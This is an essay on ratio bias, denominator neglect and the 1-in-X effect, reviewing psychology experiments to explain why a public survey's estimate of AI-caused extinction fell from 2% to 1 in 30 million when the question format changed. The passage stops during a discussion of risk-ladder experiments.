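# Ratio bias, denominator neglect and the elicitation of tiny probabilities of AI catastrophe

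## Experiments on choosing between equal and unequal chances

In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the institute asked in a different way, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller.

Psychologists studied how the wording of a chance affects people long before anyone surveyed the public about AI. They mostly used simpler material, such as bowls of tickets and trays of jelly beans. If a bowl holds ten tickets and one of them wins, the probability of drawing the winner is the ratio of winning tickets (the numerator) to all tickets (the denominator). The same chance can be written as 10%, 0.1, "1 in 10", or a frequency with a larger base, such as 10 in 100. Commentators often call "1 in 10" odds, though strictly the odds here are 1 to 9, because odds compare winners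 with losers.

Converting a frequency into a percentage is hard for many people, especially when the chance is small. Schwartz and colleagues (1997) gave three short number questions to 287 women, most of them older and nearly all with a high-school education. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* (Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero, 2014) reports that most of the women could not convert 1 in 1,000 to 0.1%.

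Ratio bias is the tendency to feel that a chance is greater when it is expressed in larger numbers, so that 10 in 100 seems better than 1 in 10. Denominator neglect means giving too much weight to the number of target cases and too little to the total number of cases. Researchers often use the terms interchangeably, but denominator neglect is a proposed explanation for the pattern of choices and feelings called ratio bias. This pattern can lead people to rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, even though the second death rate is nearly twice the first (cited in Price and Matthews, 2009, *From group diffusion to ratio bias*).

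### Bowls, tickets and jelly beans

The adult experiments grew out of a study by Miller, Turnbull and McFarland (1989), in which people read about a child who loves chocolate-chip cookies and draws one, supposedly without looking, from a jar of mostly oatmeal cookies. Some read that the jar held 1 chocolate-chip and 19 oatmeal cookies, others that it held 10 and 190. The first group was more suspicious that the child had peeked. The psychologists thought that people react to a surprising event by imagining how it might have gone otherwise. If so, the effect should appear only after the draw.

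Lee Kirkpatrick and Seymour Epstein doubted this, and in *Cognitive-Experiential Self-Theory and Subjective Probability* (1992) they reported experiments on draws that had not yet happened. In one version, participants imagined two bowls of folded tickets, where a winning ticket paid $8. The small bowl held 1 winning ticket and 9 blanks, and the large bowl held 10 winning tickets and 90 blanks. *A methodological approach to ratio bias* (Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi, 2012) reprints the results. Participants split almost evenly, with 49.4% choosing the large bowl and 50.6% the small one. The effect appeared only when the marked tickets were losers, in which case 65.4% chose the small bowl, with its single losing ticket, and 34.6% chose the large one.

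Kirkpatrick and Epstein took the even split as a sign that an imaginary draw fails to stir the intuition they were after. With trays of real jelly beans, most people did pick the larger tray. Many were also willing to pay a small sum to draw from it instead of leaving the selection to chance, even while they admitted that they knew better. (In the imaginary version they were not willing to pay.)

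Paying to draw from the large bowl matters more than choosing it, because when both bowls offer the same chance, only the payment is a mistake. A 1-in-10 chance of $8 is worth 80 cents on average, so a person who pays 10 cents for the large bowl reduces the average gain to 70 cents.

Veronika Denes-Raj and Epstein made the chances unequal in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (1994). Their participants won a dollar each time they drew a red jelly bean. The small bowl held 1 red bean in 10, and the large bowl held between 5 and 9 in 100, so the large bowl always offered a worse chance. Even so, 61% preferred 9 in 100 to 1 in 10, and 40% preferred 7 in 100. Participants said they knew the probabilities were against them but felt they had a better chance when there were more red beans. The results were similar but weaker when a red bean meant losing a dollar.

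### Two explanations

Epstein explains the effect with cognitive-experiential self-theory, in which two mental systems run in parallel. The experiential system is fast, automatic and closely tied to emotion, and it learns from concrete cases. The rational system is slow and effortful, but it can handle abstractions such as ratios. A person can picture ten winning tickets but not the relation between ten and a hundred, so the experiential system responds to the number of winners. Epstein adds that this system grasps small numbers better than large ones, so "1 in 10" is vividly a poor chance, while "10 in 100" is hazier. When the chance of winning is low, both tendencies favour the large bowl. The rational system works out the true ratio, and behaviour is a compromise between the two systems. This would explain how someone can state the odds correctly and still choose the bowl with the worse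 odds.

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd attribute ratio bias to the structure of ratios. Their paper *Numeracy, Ratio Bias, and Denominator Neglect in Judgments of Risk and Probability* (2008) builds on fuzzy-trace theory, in which people store both the exact figures and their rough meaning, or gist, and reason mostly from the gist even when they remember the figures. Ratios are hard to reason about this way because one class is part of another. The winning tickets count both as winners and as part of the total.

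Young children make a similar mistake. A child who is shown a picture of many cows and a few horses and asked whether there are more cows or more animals will often answer "cows", despite knowing that cows are animals. On the fuzzy-trace account, as *The class inclusion question* describes it, the child compares cows with horses because that comparison is more salient than the one between cows and all the animals. Adults choosing between two bowls would go wrong in a similar way. They notice the winners and lose track of the larger class that includes them, so they compare ten winners with one. They understand ratios, but nothing prompts them to use that knowledge.

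If that is right, displays that separate the classes should reduce the error, and Reyna and Brainerd hold that they do. Some work on graphs is consistent with this. Stone and colleagues showed people the risk of gum disease with two brands of toothpaste. A bar graph of the number of users who would get the disease produced large differences in what people would pay for each brand. Price and Matthews report that the differences were much smaller with a stacked bar graph that also showed the total number of users, and about the same size as with plain probabilities.

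The two theories predict the same choice when the chance of winning is low, but different choices when it is high, say 9 in 10 against 90 in 100. Epstein's two tendencies then conflict, because the number of winners still favours the large bowl while "9 in 10" vividly conveys a good chance, so the bias should vanish. Reyna and Brainerd predict that people will still choose the large bowl. The evidence is thin and conflicting. Kirkpatrick and Epstein's participants split 84 to 76, which fits Epstein's prediction. When Passerini and colleagues repeated the task, 21 of 24 students chose the large bowl, which fits Reyna and Brainerd's prediction, but half of those students had first said they had no preference and chose only because they had to.

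Price and Matthews found that people can give the denominator too much weight, which neither theory's usual examples would lead one to expect. They asked students to imagine eating at a restaurant, or drinking tap water, along with 0, 9, 99 or 999 other people, and then learning of a contaminant that gave each person a 1% or a 20% chance of serious illness. The stated chance did not depend on the size of the group, which was the denominator, yet students felt safer as the group grew. Only one of the 29 students whose answers were analyzed leaned the other way. The same thing happened with a lottery, where students thought they were less likely to be picked as the number of players grew. That effect went away when the scenario also gave the number of people who would be picked. When a health scenario gave the number of people who would be affected but not the total, the effect reversed and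 ordinary ratio bias returned.

So people do not always neglect denominators. They rely on whichever number stands out, which in the jelly-bean game is the count of red beans. Fuzzy-trace theory can explain this more easily than Epstein's theory can, because salience is already central to it, though a total number of diners is also the kind of concrete count that Epstein's experiential system responds to. The result is a reason to be cautious about applying the jelly-bean finding to surveys. When a question asks for "a 1-in-X chance", the numerator is always 1, so only the denominator can stand out.

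### How well the effect holds up

In Denes-Raj and Epstein's experiments, the small bowl always offered the better chance, so anyone who was bored or guessing would have looked biased about half the time. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007), in *Innumeracy and incentives*, avoided this problem by giving the small urn the better chance in some rounds and the large urn in others. Their students played 300 rounds on a computer. The small urn held 1 to 4 red marbles in 10, and the large urn held ten times as many in 100, plus or minus one, two or three. A student might face 1 in 10 against 7 in 100 in one round and 1 in 10 against 13 in 100 in another.

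Students picked the better urn 75.5% of the time when it was the large one and only 59.0% of the time when it was the small one. The gap of 16.5 percentage points shows that the bias is real and measures its size. Students also often picked the small urn when the large one was better, which ratio bias cannot explain. Similar carelessness probably accounts for a good part of the 61% from 1994.

Dale and colleagues also paid some students 5 or 10 cents for every red marble. Among students who were paid for only half the rounds, pay raised the share of correct choices, but the gap between the two kinds of round did not shrink and, if anything, widened slightly. A student who always chose well would earn only about 30 cents more over the whole session than one who chose at random, so the experiment is weak evidence of what large payments would do. In the sessions where pay stayed the same throughout,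 practice reduced the bias somewhat, from 12 points in the first half to 8 in the second.

The version with equal chances has held up less well than the unequal one. Passerini and colleagues noticed that many of the classic scenarios told participants the proportions were identical and then suggested that they might *feel* otherwise. Several also lacked a "no preference" option. In one lottery scenario, 45% of students treated the two lotteries as equal with the original wording, compared with 87% when the suggestive sentence was removed. The folded-ticket task had no such sentence, so the researchers only added a "no preference" option, which 23 of 25 students chose in the version with a 1-in-10 chance of winning. Much of the preference between equal bowls therefore seems to come from the suggestive wording and the missing "no preference" option. That criticism does not apply to the unequal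 bowls, where one offers a better chance of winning and participants have a reason to choose it.

People who are good with numbers choose the better chance more often. Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, tested the numeracy of 172 undergraduates, meaning their ability to understand and use ratios, probabilities and other numbers. The students then chose between two trays in a real draw for a candy bar. The small tray gave a 10% chance of winning and the large tray gave 9%. Of the more numerate half, 73% chose the small tray. Of the less numerate half, 52% did, which is close to the 50% expected from random choice.

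Corser and colleagues also timed a longer series of choices. When the tray with more winners had the worse chance, slower answers were more often right, as Epstein would expect if the rational system needs time to overrule the other system. But on the first such trial each student saw, numeracy still predicted accuracy but response time did not. The evidence that people make a fast mistake and then slowly correct it is therefore weaker than the full series suggests.

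Education and numeracy are distinct. Ghazal and colleagues recruited 5,408 people in the Netherlands through a newspaper article and a national numeracy survey, and 30% to 50% of them held graduate degrees. Participants read about a heart drug trial in which 80 of 800 people without the drug died, compared with 16 of 100 who took it. The drug was harmful, since the death rate was 16% with it and 10% without it, but comparing only the number of deaths can make the drug seem effective. In the newspaper group, 74% judged it correctly. The other quarter did not, even though they had read an article on statistics and volunteered to have their own skills tested.

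Once numeracy was known, education added almost nothing to the prediction of accuracy. In a regression that also included age and gender, the standardised weight was 0.19 for numeracy and 0.045 for education. Even the full model explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The more numerate were also less likely to be sure of a wrong answer, with 8% of the highest scorers overconfident compared with 27% of the lowest.

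The gap can be much wider in groups with a broader range of ability. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* reviews a similar task in which 5 of 100 treated patients died, compared with 80 of 800 untreated ones, so the treatment halved the risk. When the figures were given only as numbers, 71% of people with low numeracy overestimated the reduction, compared with 25% of people with high numeracy. Attention also matters in online surveys. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* reports that, in Japanese samples, 73.4% of participants who passed a check on whether they had read the instructions chose the higher probability, compared with 61.5% of those who failed it.

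### From bowls to very small probabilities

All of these experiments gave participants the probabilities. Participants compared two ratios or said how one ratio felt to them, and nobody had to estimate the probability of an event whose true chance is unknown. The ratios were also large. Dale and colleagues used ratios between 7% and 43%, and Price and Matthews went down to 1%. The smallest chances were in the lottery scenario that Passerini and colleagues borrowed from Denes-Raj, Epstein and Cole (1995), which compares 1 winning number in 1,000 with 10 in 10,000. Both chances are 30,000 times larger than one in 30 million. With a neutral text and a fair set of answers, 90% of students said that the lotteries were equal.

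It is not clear that ratio bias would even push survey answers down. Suppose that a respondent thinks of 2% as 2 in 100. To someone with ratio bias, 1 in 50 should feel smaller than that, so a respondent trying to match the feeling with "1 in X" would choose an X below 50 and report a higher probability. People whose sense of the risk is already well under 1 in 100 would report a lower probability, since someone who gives the denominator too little weight must write a bigger one before the chance feels small enough. But the distortion in the jelly-bean game, which made 7 in 100 look better than 1 in 10 to 40% of the players, is far smaller than a drop by a factor of 600,000.

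## Experiments on how the answer format changes risk estimates

People have beliefs and fears about cancer and malaria that they do not have about a tray of jelly beans, so ratio bias might work differently with real risks. Yamagishi's participants judged cancer to be worse when the figures were given per 10,000 people than per 100, which suggests that the bias persists. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, report the same effect for other well-known causes of death, whatever the actual rate. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, point out that the design may have exaggerated the effect. Participants saw the two sets of figures in sessions a week apart and read the denominator only at the start of each session, so some may have forgotten it by the time they rated the later causes.

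Bonner and Newell found a similar pattern with periods of time. Most of their participants thought a cause of death was riskier when they read the number of deaths per year (36,500 Australians dying of cancer) than the number per day (100), though a minority leaned the other way. Bonner and Newell also reworded the sentences to draw attention to either the deaths or the period, but this made no difference. Price and Matthews argue that people rely on whichever number stands out, but acknowledge that this study doesn't support their view.

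### Percentages and frequencies

The format also affects professionals' judgments. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judge whether a patient will become violent. Clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than after reading that violence was "20% likely", according to *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up study. Slovic and colleagues think frequencies evoke more frightening images of violent patients than percentages do.

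The effect of format seems to depend on numeracy. In a small experiment that the psychologist Ellen Peters describes in *Numeracy and risk perception*, people read about Mr. Jones, who was about to leave a psychiatric hospital. They were told that of every 100 patients similar to him, either "10%" or "10" would commit an act of violence in the following months. Less numerate people gave him an average risk rating of 2.5 after reading the percentage and 3.9 after reading the frequency. More numerate people gave nearly the same rating for both formats (3.7 and 3.8), presumably because they could convert one to the other themselves.

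### The 1-in-X effect

Pighin and colleagues found that a risk of 1 in 200 felt larger than a risk of 5 in 1,000, the reverse of what denominator neglect predicts. They asked 63 women in an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya, and told some that the risk of catching malaria there was 1 in 200 and others that it was 5 in 1,000. On a seven-point scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", the women rated the probability at 3.8 on average when they read "1 in 200" and at 3.1 when they read "5 in 1,000". They also said that the first figure would worry them more. This is the 1-in-X effect, in which a chance feels larger when written with a numerator of 1 than as an equal ratio of bigger numbers.

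The difference disappeared when Pighin and colleagues compared 3 in 48 with 10 in 160, where neither numerator is 1, which suggests that people aren't just responding to the smaller denominator. Only 66 people took part, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but a comparison of 2 in 5 with 40 in 100 gave the same result. The researchers also put the malaria question to 56 doctors, who gave both versions an average rating of 4.5. Expertise may therefore protect people from this effect, though it did not protect Slovic's clinicians from the frequency effect.

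Differences in how experiments present ratios may partly explain how ratio bias and the 1-in-X effect can both be real. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, note that ratio-bias experiments typically show people two ratios side by side, while 1-in-X experiments show each person only one. Seeing both ratios makes it easy to notice that one bowl has ten winners and the other has one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yamagishi's participants showed ratio bias while rating one figure at a time, though none of the cancer figures had a numerator of 1. Some evidence suggests that people find it easier to imagine an event when its chance has a numerator of 1, but the cause of the 1-in-X effect remains unsettled.

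The effect shrinks when people have to answer with a number. Sirota and colleagues gave 975 online participants the risks of catching four diseases abroad, written either as 1 in X or as a ratio of larger numbers. The risks ranged from 1.2% to 33.3%. Answers for the two formats differed by 0.63 standard deviations on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", but by only 0.19 on numerical scales. On the numerical scales, people overestimated the true risk by 6.0 percentage points in the 1 in X format and by 3.5 points in the other. Less numerate people made larger errors overall, but the format affected them no more than it affected others.

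The answer format can also change what people do with their money. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave each of their 1,039 participants £1 and a choice between losing 5 pence for certain and entering a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the pound. In one version, which described the lottery as tickets in a bowl, 29% chose it when 1 in 20 tickets lost and 46% chose it when 5 in 100 did. The gap remained when the certain loss rose to 6 pence, which made the lottery the better choice on average, but disappeared at 7 pence, so the format affected only close decisions.

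### Asking people for a number

In all of these studies the researchers supplied the probability. Experiments in which people had to produce the number themselves found much larger effects.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 74 people in Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 participants that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000. The motor-accident group gave higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes on the full list, and its estimates for a typical cause were about twice as high. The proportional gap was widest for rare causes. The motor-accident group estimated 379 deaths from botulism and the electrocution group estimated 88, while the true figure was about 2. For heart disease, the estimates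 were 25,900 and 21,503, while the true figure was 738,000.

This result matters for surveys of small risks for two reasons. The reference event had a real but modest effect, as a reference figure 50 times larger only doubled the typical answer. Neither figure made people accurate, since both groups greatly overestimated the rarest causes and underestimated the most common ones.

In *Judged Lethality* (1983), Baruch Fischhoff and Don MacGregor asked participants how deadly various conditions are for people who have them, and put the question in four equivalent ways. For influenza, one group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have it die. A second group were told how many people had influenza and estimated how many died. A third were told how many died and estimated how many survived. A fourth estimated how many people survive for each one who dies. In the first of two experiments,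 158 people answered questions about 20 conditions. The table converts their average answers into deaths per 100,000 people affected.

| What people estimated | Influenza | Diabetes | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people affected | 393 | 487 | 13,011 |
| Deaths, given the number affected | 6 | 101 | 3,666 |
| Survivors for each death | 26 | 52 | 131 |
| Survivors, given the number of deaths | 511 | 5,666 | 27,477 |
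| *Public health statistics* | 6 | 800 | 16,250 |

The four groups ranked the conditions in much the same order but gave very different numbers. Depending on the question, their answers made diabetes seem seven times as deadly as it was or one-fifteenth as deadly.

The question about survivors for each death is very close to the 1-in-X format, since 99 survivors for each death means a 1-in-100 chance of dying. It produced the lowest estimates for most conditions. For heart attacks, participants' answers implied about 760 survivors for each death, compared with about 5 in the statistics. The question also produced the least agreement between participants and the largest errors, with the typical individual answer wrong by a factor of about 33, versus 10 to 12 for the other questions. Five of the 40 people who received it ignored the instructions and answered in percentages.

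The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In a second experiment with ten of the conditions, the survivors-per-death group again gave the lowest estimates, but by a much smaller margin. The typical estimate from the deaths-per-100,000 question was about two and a half times higher than the one from the survivors-per-death question, compared with about eleven times higher for the same ten conditions in the first experiment.

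Fischhoff and MacGregor could not fully explain the pattern. If people avoided writing very large numbers, the survivors-per-death group's numbers would have been too small, but they were too large. If a question about survivors made death seem remote, both survivor questions should have lowered the estimates, but one of them produced the highest of all. The researchers suggested that people may have no single belief about how deadly a disease is, only separate bits of knowledge that different questions bring up.

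In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1994), Slovic and Monahan varied only the answer scale. They gave 191 young adults, most of them students, short descriptions of 32 imaginary psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years. Half the participants circled a number on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The other half used a scale with several small options, which started with "less than 1 chance in 1,000", then 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and ended at "greater than 40%". The average estimate was 44% on the first scale and 12% on the second.

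Experience did not help much. When 137 forensic clinicians, with an average of 12 years in practice, rated eight of the same patients, their average estimate was 41% on one scale and 19% on the other. They labelled the patient dangerous in about a third of their judgments whichever scale they used, so the scale seems to have changed their numbers but not their opinion of the patients.

Slovic and Monahan concluded that people treat the options on a probability scale as ranks and pay little attention to what the numbers mean. The students' thresholds for danger support this. The typical student began to call patients dangerous at 60% on the ordinary scale and at 20% on the second scale, and both points were about 60% of the way along their scales. The order of the patients hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.95 between the students' average ratings on the two scales. But the second scale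 also lumped together everything above 40%, so the drop reflects the missing high options as well as the added low ones.

### Four mechanisms

These experiments suggest four reasons why a person might give a different answer after switching from the percent format to the 1-in-X format.

Denominator neglect would make X count for too little, so someone who believes that a risk is 1 in 10,000 might write 1 in 50,000. The switch should then lower estimates of very small risks, though it could raise estimates of risks above 1%. The 1-in-X effect should also lower estimates, because someone who gives a lot of weight to the single case needs a bigger X to offset it. The effect seems to hold when 1 in X is compared with percentages too, since Pighin, Bogani and colleagues cite an experiment in which more people wanted a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance of winning than one with a "3.7%" chance.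 But the measured distortions are small. Sirota's participants put risks that averaged 14% at about 20% when they read them as 1 in X and at about 18% when they read the other ratios. The rarest disease had a 1-in-83 chance, so the relative effect could be larger for much rarer events.

Anchoring on reference events can change answers even when the format stays the same. A person who has just read that some accident has a 1-in-a-million chance may start from that figure and adjust up or down, usually not far enough. On this account, switching from percentages to "1 in X" has no effect by itself. Answers fall if the new question includes examples of very rare events, and they should rise again if the researcher keeps the format but uses more common examples.

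The range of the scale matters if people pick a position first and then read off the number. A person who thinks a patient's risk is low, but not the lowest possible, might choose the second-lowest option, which was 10% on one of Slovic and Monahan's scales and 1 in 1,000 on the other. Percentages stop at 100 and most people use whole ones, whereas the X in "1 in X" can be as large as they like. Switching from percentages to "1 in X" should therefore lower estimates, possibly by several orders of magnitude. It should do this for common risks as well as rare ones and leave their order mostly intact.

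Rounding is different because the person has a smaller number in mind than the one they report. Someone who thinks a risk is about 1 in 5,000 may write 1%, since that is the lowest familiar percentage and 0.02% looks odd. In the 1-in-X format, the same person would write 1 in 5,000. Their reported probability falls by a factor of 50, though their belief hasn't changed. People who had rounded down to 0% would report a higher probability, and anyone who had said 20% should now say 1 in 5.

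Rounding cannot account for most of what Slovic and Monahan found. On the scale with steps of 10, the students chose 0% or 10% for only 10.8% of their judgments. If they had been rounding to the nearest option, those would be all the cases they thought were below 15%. On the finer scale, however, 67.7% of judgments were at 10% or less. Rounding also doesn't explain Fischhoff and MacGregor's result for heart attacks, where the estimated chance of dying was 13% with one question and about 0.13% with another. People answering per 100,000 had no need to round 0.13% up to 13%.

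A survey could separate these two mechanisms by asking about a fairly common risk in both formats. If people are only rounding, those who say 20% in one format will say about 1 in 5 in the other. If they are choosing a position on a scale, their estimates of the common risk will fall too.

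## The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public

The figure of 1 in 30 million comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside a much larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Between June and October 2022, the institute brought together 89 superforecasters, who have a record of very accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts in private, then worked in teams, where they explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. The institute paid for persuasive arguments, but few participants changed their minds, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

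Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). For questions due to resolve by 2024 or 2030, the institute set money aside to reward accuracy. That doesn't work for questions about 2100, because hardly anyone cares about winning $10 that far in the future. On those questions, participants gave their own estimates without a reward for accuracy, and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, with a reward for coming close. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

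Nobody can yet score the extinction forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

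### Two surveys of the same people

The institute also wanted to know how ordinary people would answer, and whether asking differently would change their answers. It gave some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants were mostly from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute.

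When asked for percentages, respondents gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. According to Rodriguez and Harris, Karger's first thought was that the institute could have skipped the tournament and just asked random people on the internet.

The institute went back to the same pool and showed respondents ten reference events, which are events of known probability listed for comparison. They included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

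| Risk by 2100 | Percent format | 1-in-X format, with reference events | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 15 million ÷ 20 = 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 30 million ÷ 50 = 600,000-fold |

The two new figures are easy to mix up, but the smaller one must be the chance of extinction caused by AI, since that is only one of the ways humanity could die out.

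With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance to about 270. If the second estimate is right, a person is 100 times more likely to be killed by lightning than humanity is to be wiped out by AI this century.

The ratio between the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Slovic and Monahan's students likewise changed their numbers far more than their ranking of the patients. So respondents in both surveys may have had roughly the same view of how AI compares with other dangers, but no firm idea of what number to put on the risk from AI.

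### Why the cause is unclear

The institute switched from percentages to "1 in X" and, at the same time, showed respondents a list of reference events. Either change, or the combination, could have lowered the answers. Of the four mechanisms described earlier, anchoring on the examples depends on the list, while rounding and the 1-in-X effect depend on the format. The range of the scale could involve both, because "1 in X" allows tiny answers and people learn from the list which tiny answers are normal.

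The respondents had also answered once before, so some may have tried to stay consistent with their first answers, which would have made the fall smaller. Others may have taken the new question and its list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high. Asking a separate group the percent question twice would show how much of the change comes from being asked again.

The median can also move a long way when very few people change their answers. Suppose 49 of 100 respondents think extinction is practically impossible and the other 51 put it at 2% or a little more. The median is 2%. If three of the people who said 2% switch to 1 in 30 million, the median drops to 1 in 30 million. The real answers were probably less sharply divided than this, and Karger says that the public changed their beliefs a lot. But working out how far a typical respondent moved requires each person's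 pair of answers, not just the two medians.

Rounding is probably not the main cause. A person who thinks the chance is 1 in 30 million and rounds to a whole percentage should write 0%, or perhaps 1%. At least half of the respondents wrote 2% or more for AI, and at least half wrote 5% or more for extinction from any cause. Rounding could produce those medians only if many people treat 5% as the smallest number worth writing down.

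That isn't absurd, given an anecdote Karger tells in Rodriguez and Harris. A New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan replied, in Karger's paraphrase, that an optimist should lean toward a low number, then gave about 15%. Karger thinks people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. They get little practice with events that rare in everyday life.

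### Choosing the lowest number on the list

Karger's team later repeated the exercise with the lowest reference events removed, and several respondents chose the lowest remaining number. Karger thinks these people may be very badly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match how often things happen. Another possibility Karger raises is that they may be using the number to say that the risk is very low, without meaning it as a measurement. Karger isn't sure how much weight to give their answers.

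If the second reading is right, the figure of 1 in 30 million depends heavily on which examples the institute picked, and a list with rarer events would have produced an even smaller number. The 2% from the first survey is no more reliable, because someone who wants to say "very unlikely" on a scale from 0 to 100 might well write 2.

But copying the lowest number on the list can't explain all the answers. If most people had copied it for both questions, the two medians would have been the same, and they differ by a factor of two. Both medians are also smaller than the chance of a newborn becoming president, so the typical respondent didn't copy that figure. Karger says only that "several" people chose the lowest number, which could be a small part of the sample. The test does show that the examples affect some answers when the format stays the same.

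### Can ratio bias explain the fall?

Taken literally, ratio bias would lead someone who thinks of 2% as 2 in 100 to choose an X slightly below 50, a small change in the wrong direction.

For a rough estimate of the effect's size, suppose that a chance feels as large as *n* ÷ *N*^*a*, where *n* is the number of target cases, *N* is the total and *a* measures how much the total counts. A person with an *a* of 1 judges ratios correctly, and a lower *a* means more denominator neglect. In Denes-Raj and Epstein's jelly-bean game, 40% of players preferred 7 red beans in 100 to 1 in 10. A player who found the two trays equally attractive would have an *a* of about 0.85. To match 2 in 100, that player would write "1 in 44", which is 2.3%.

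The prediction changes if people take in "2%" as a plain quantity and neglect the denominator only when they have to write one. The experiment on Mr. Jones, the psychiatric patient, gives this some support, because less numerate people found "10%" less alarming than "10 out of 100". People would then have to exaggerate X before the chance felt small enough. The same jelly-bean player would turn 2% into about 1 in 100, so the estimate would at least fall, but only by half.

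Getting from 2% to 1 in 30 million would take an *a* of about 0.23. Anyone who gave totals that little weight would rather draw from a tray with 2 red beans in 100 than from one with 1 in 10. Denes-Raj and Epstein never offered so few red beans in the large tray, and most of their players already chose the small tray when the large one held 7.

People can also give the denominator too much weight. Price and Matthews found that students felt safer in larger groups of diners. If respondents reacted to a large X in the same way, they would have needed only a moderately large number to express that extinction was unlikely, and so would have reported higher probabilities.

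A looser version of denominator neglect fits better. The jelly-bean trays held 10 or 100 beans, and most people have a decent sense of how those numbers differ. They may have almost no sense of how 30,000 differs from 30 million, beyond both being huge. If so, an *a* estimated from trays is a poor guide to how people handle very large denominators, and someone could write either number to express the same vague belief. This is close to Karger's view that people can't tell very small probabilities apart.

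I would be a mistake, though, to treat this as a full explanation.

It explains why the answers could move by several orders of magnitude, but not why they moved down. Something else has to push respondents toward denominators in the millions, and the obvious candidates are the reference events and the habit of using "1 in X" for very rare things.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post written with the institute, cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, rather than ratio bias or denominator neglect, when it discusses the instability of tiny probabilities. On this account, people usually treat the probability of very unlikely events as zero, but give these events too much weight once someone asks about them. That would be a reason to suspect that 2% is too high, but it doesn't explain the gap between the surveys, because both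 asked people to think about extinction.

In a comment on the post, Stan Pinsent argues that people rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so 0.001% may feel like it covers the most unlikely events. He therefore expects people to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse. If he is right, the percent format inflates small estimates, but it is still unclear whether the list of rare events corrected this error or made the estimates too low.

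### The examples or the format?

Readers of the institute's announcement argued about this in the comments. One called the result strong evidence of anchoring and thought the anchoring worked in both directions, since people who see a percentage sign start from the range between 1 and 99. Another replied that a list of very improbable events should have a bigger effect than the switch from percentages to "1 in X", and offered to bet on it if anyone ran a follow-up.

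The first commenter expected the effect to survive even with hardly any examples. People mostly see "1 in X" used for things like lotteries, where the chance is one in a million, and percentages used for things like elections, where the chance is usually between 5% and 95%. Each format would then suggest its own range of answers. The commenter added that 0.1% feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high. That matches the 1-in-X effect that Pighin and colleagues found, and it gives people who think extinction is very unlikely a reason to write a large X.

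An exchange in Rodriguez and Harris illustrates both forces. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, for the chance that a given American will die from a bee or wasp sting, as "one in X", and suggested some possible answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, lower than all of them. Karger then mentioned that the chance of death by lightning is about 1 in 300,000, and Rodriguez changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, so the lightning example raised the estimate and made it more accurate. This is only one person's guess, but it shows that an example can push answers up or down, depending on whether people think the risk in question is more or less likely than the example.

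*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) provides better evidence. In three experiments, people estimated the likelihood of ordinary hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some participants also saw other risks for comparison, in one experiment on a risk ladder, which is a list of hazards of known likelihood.

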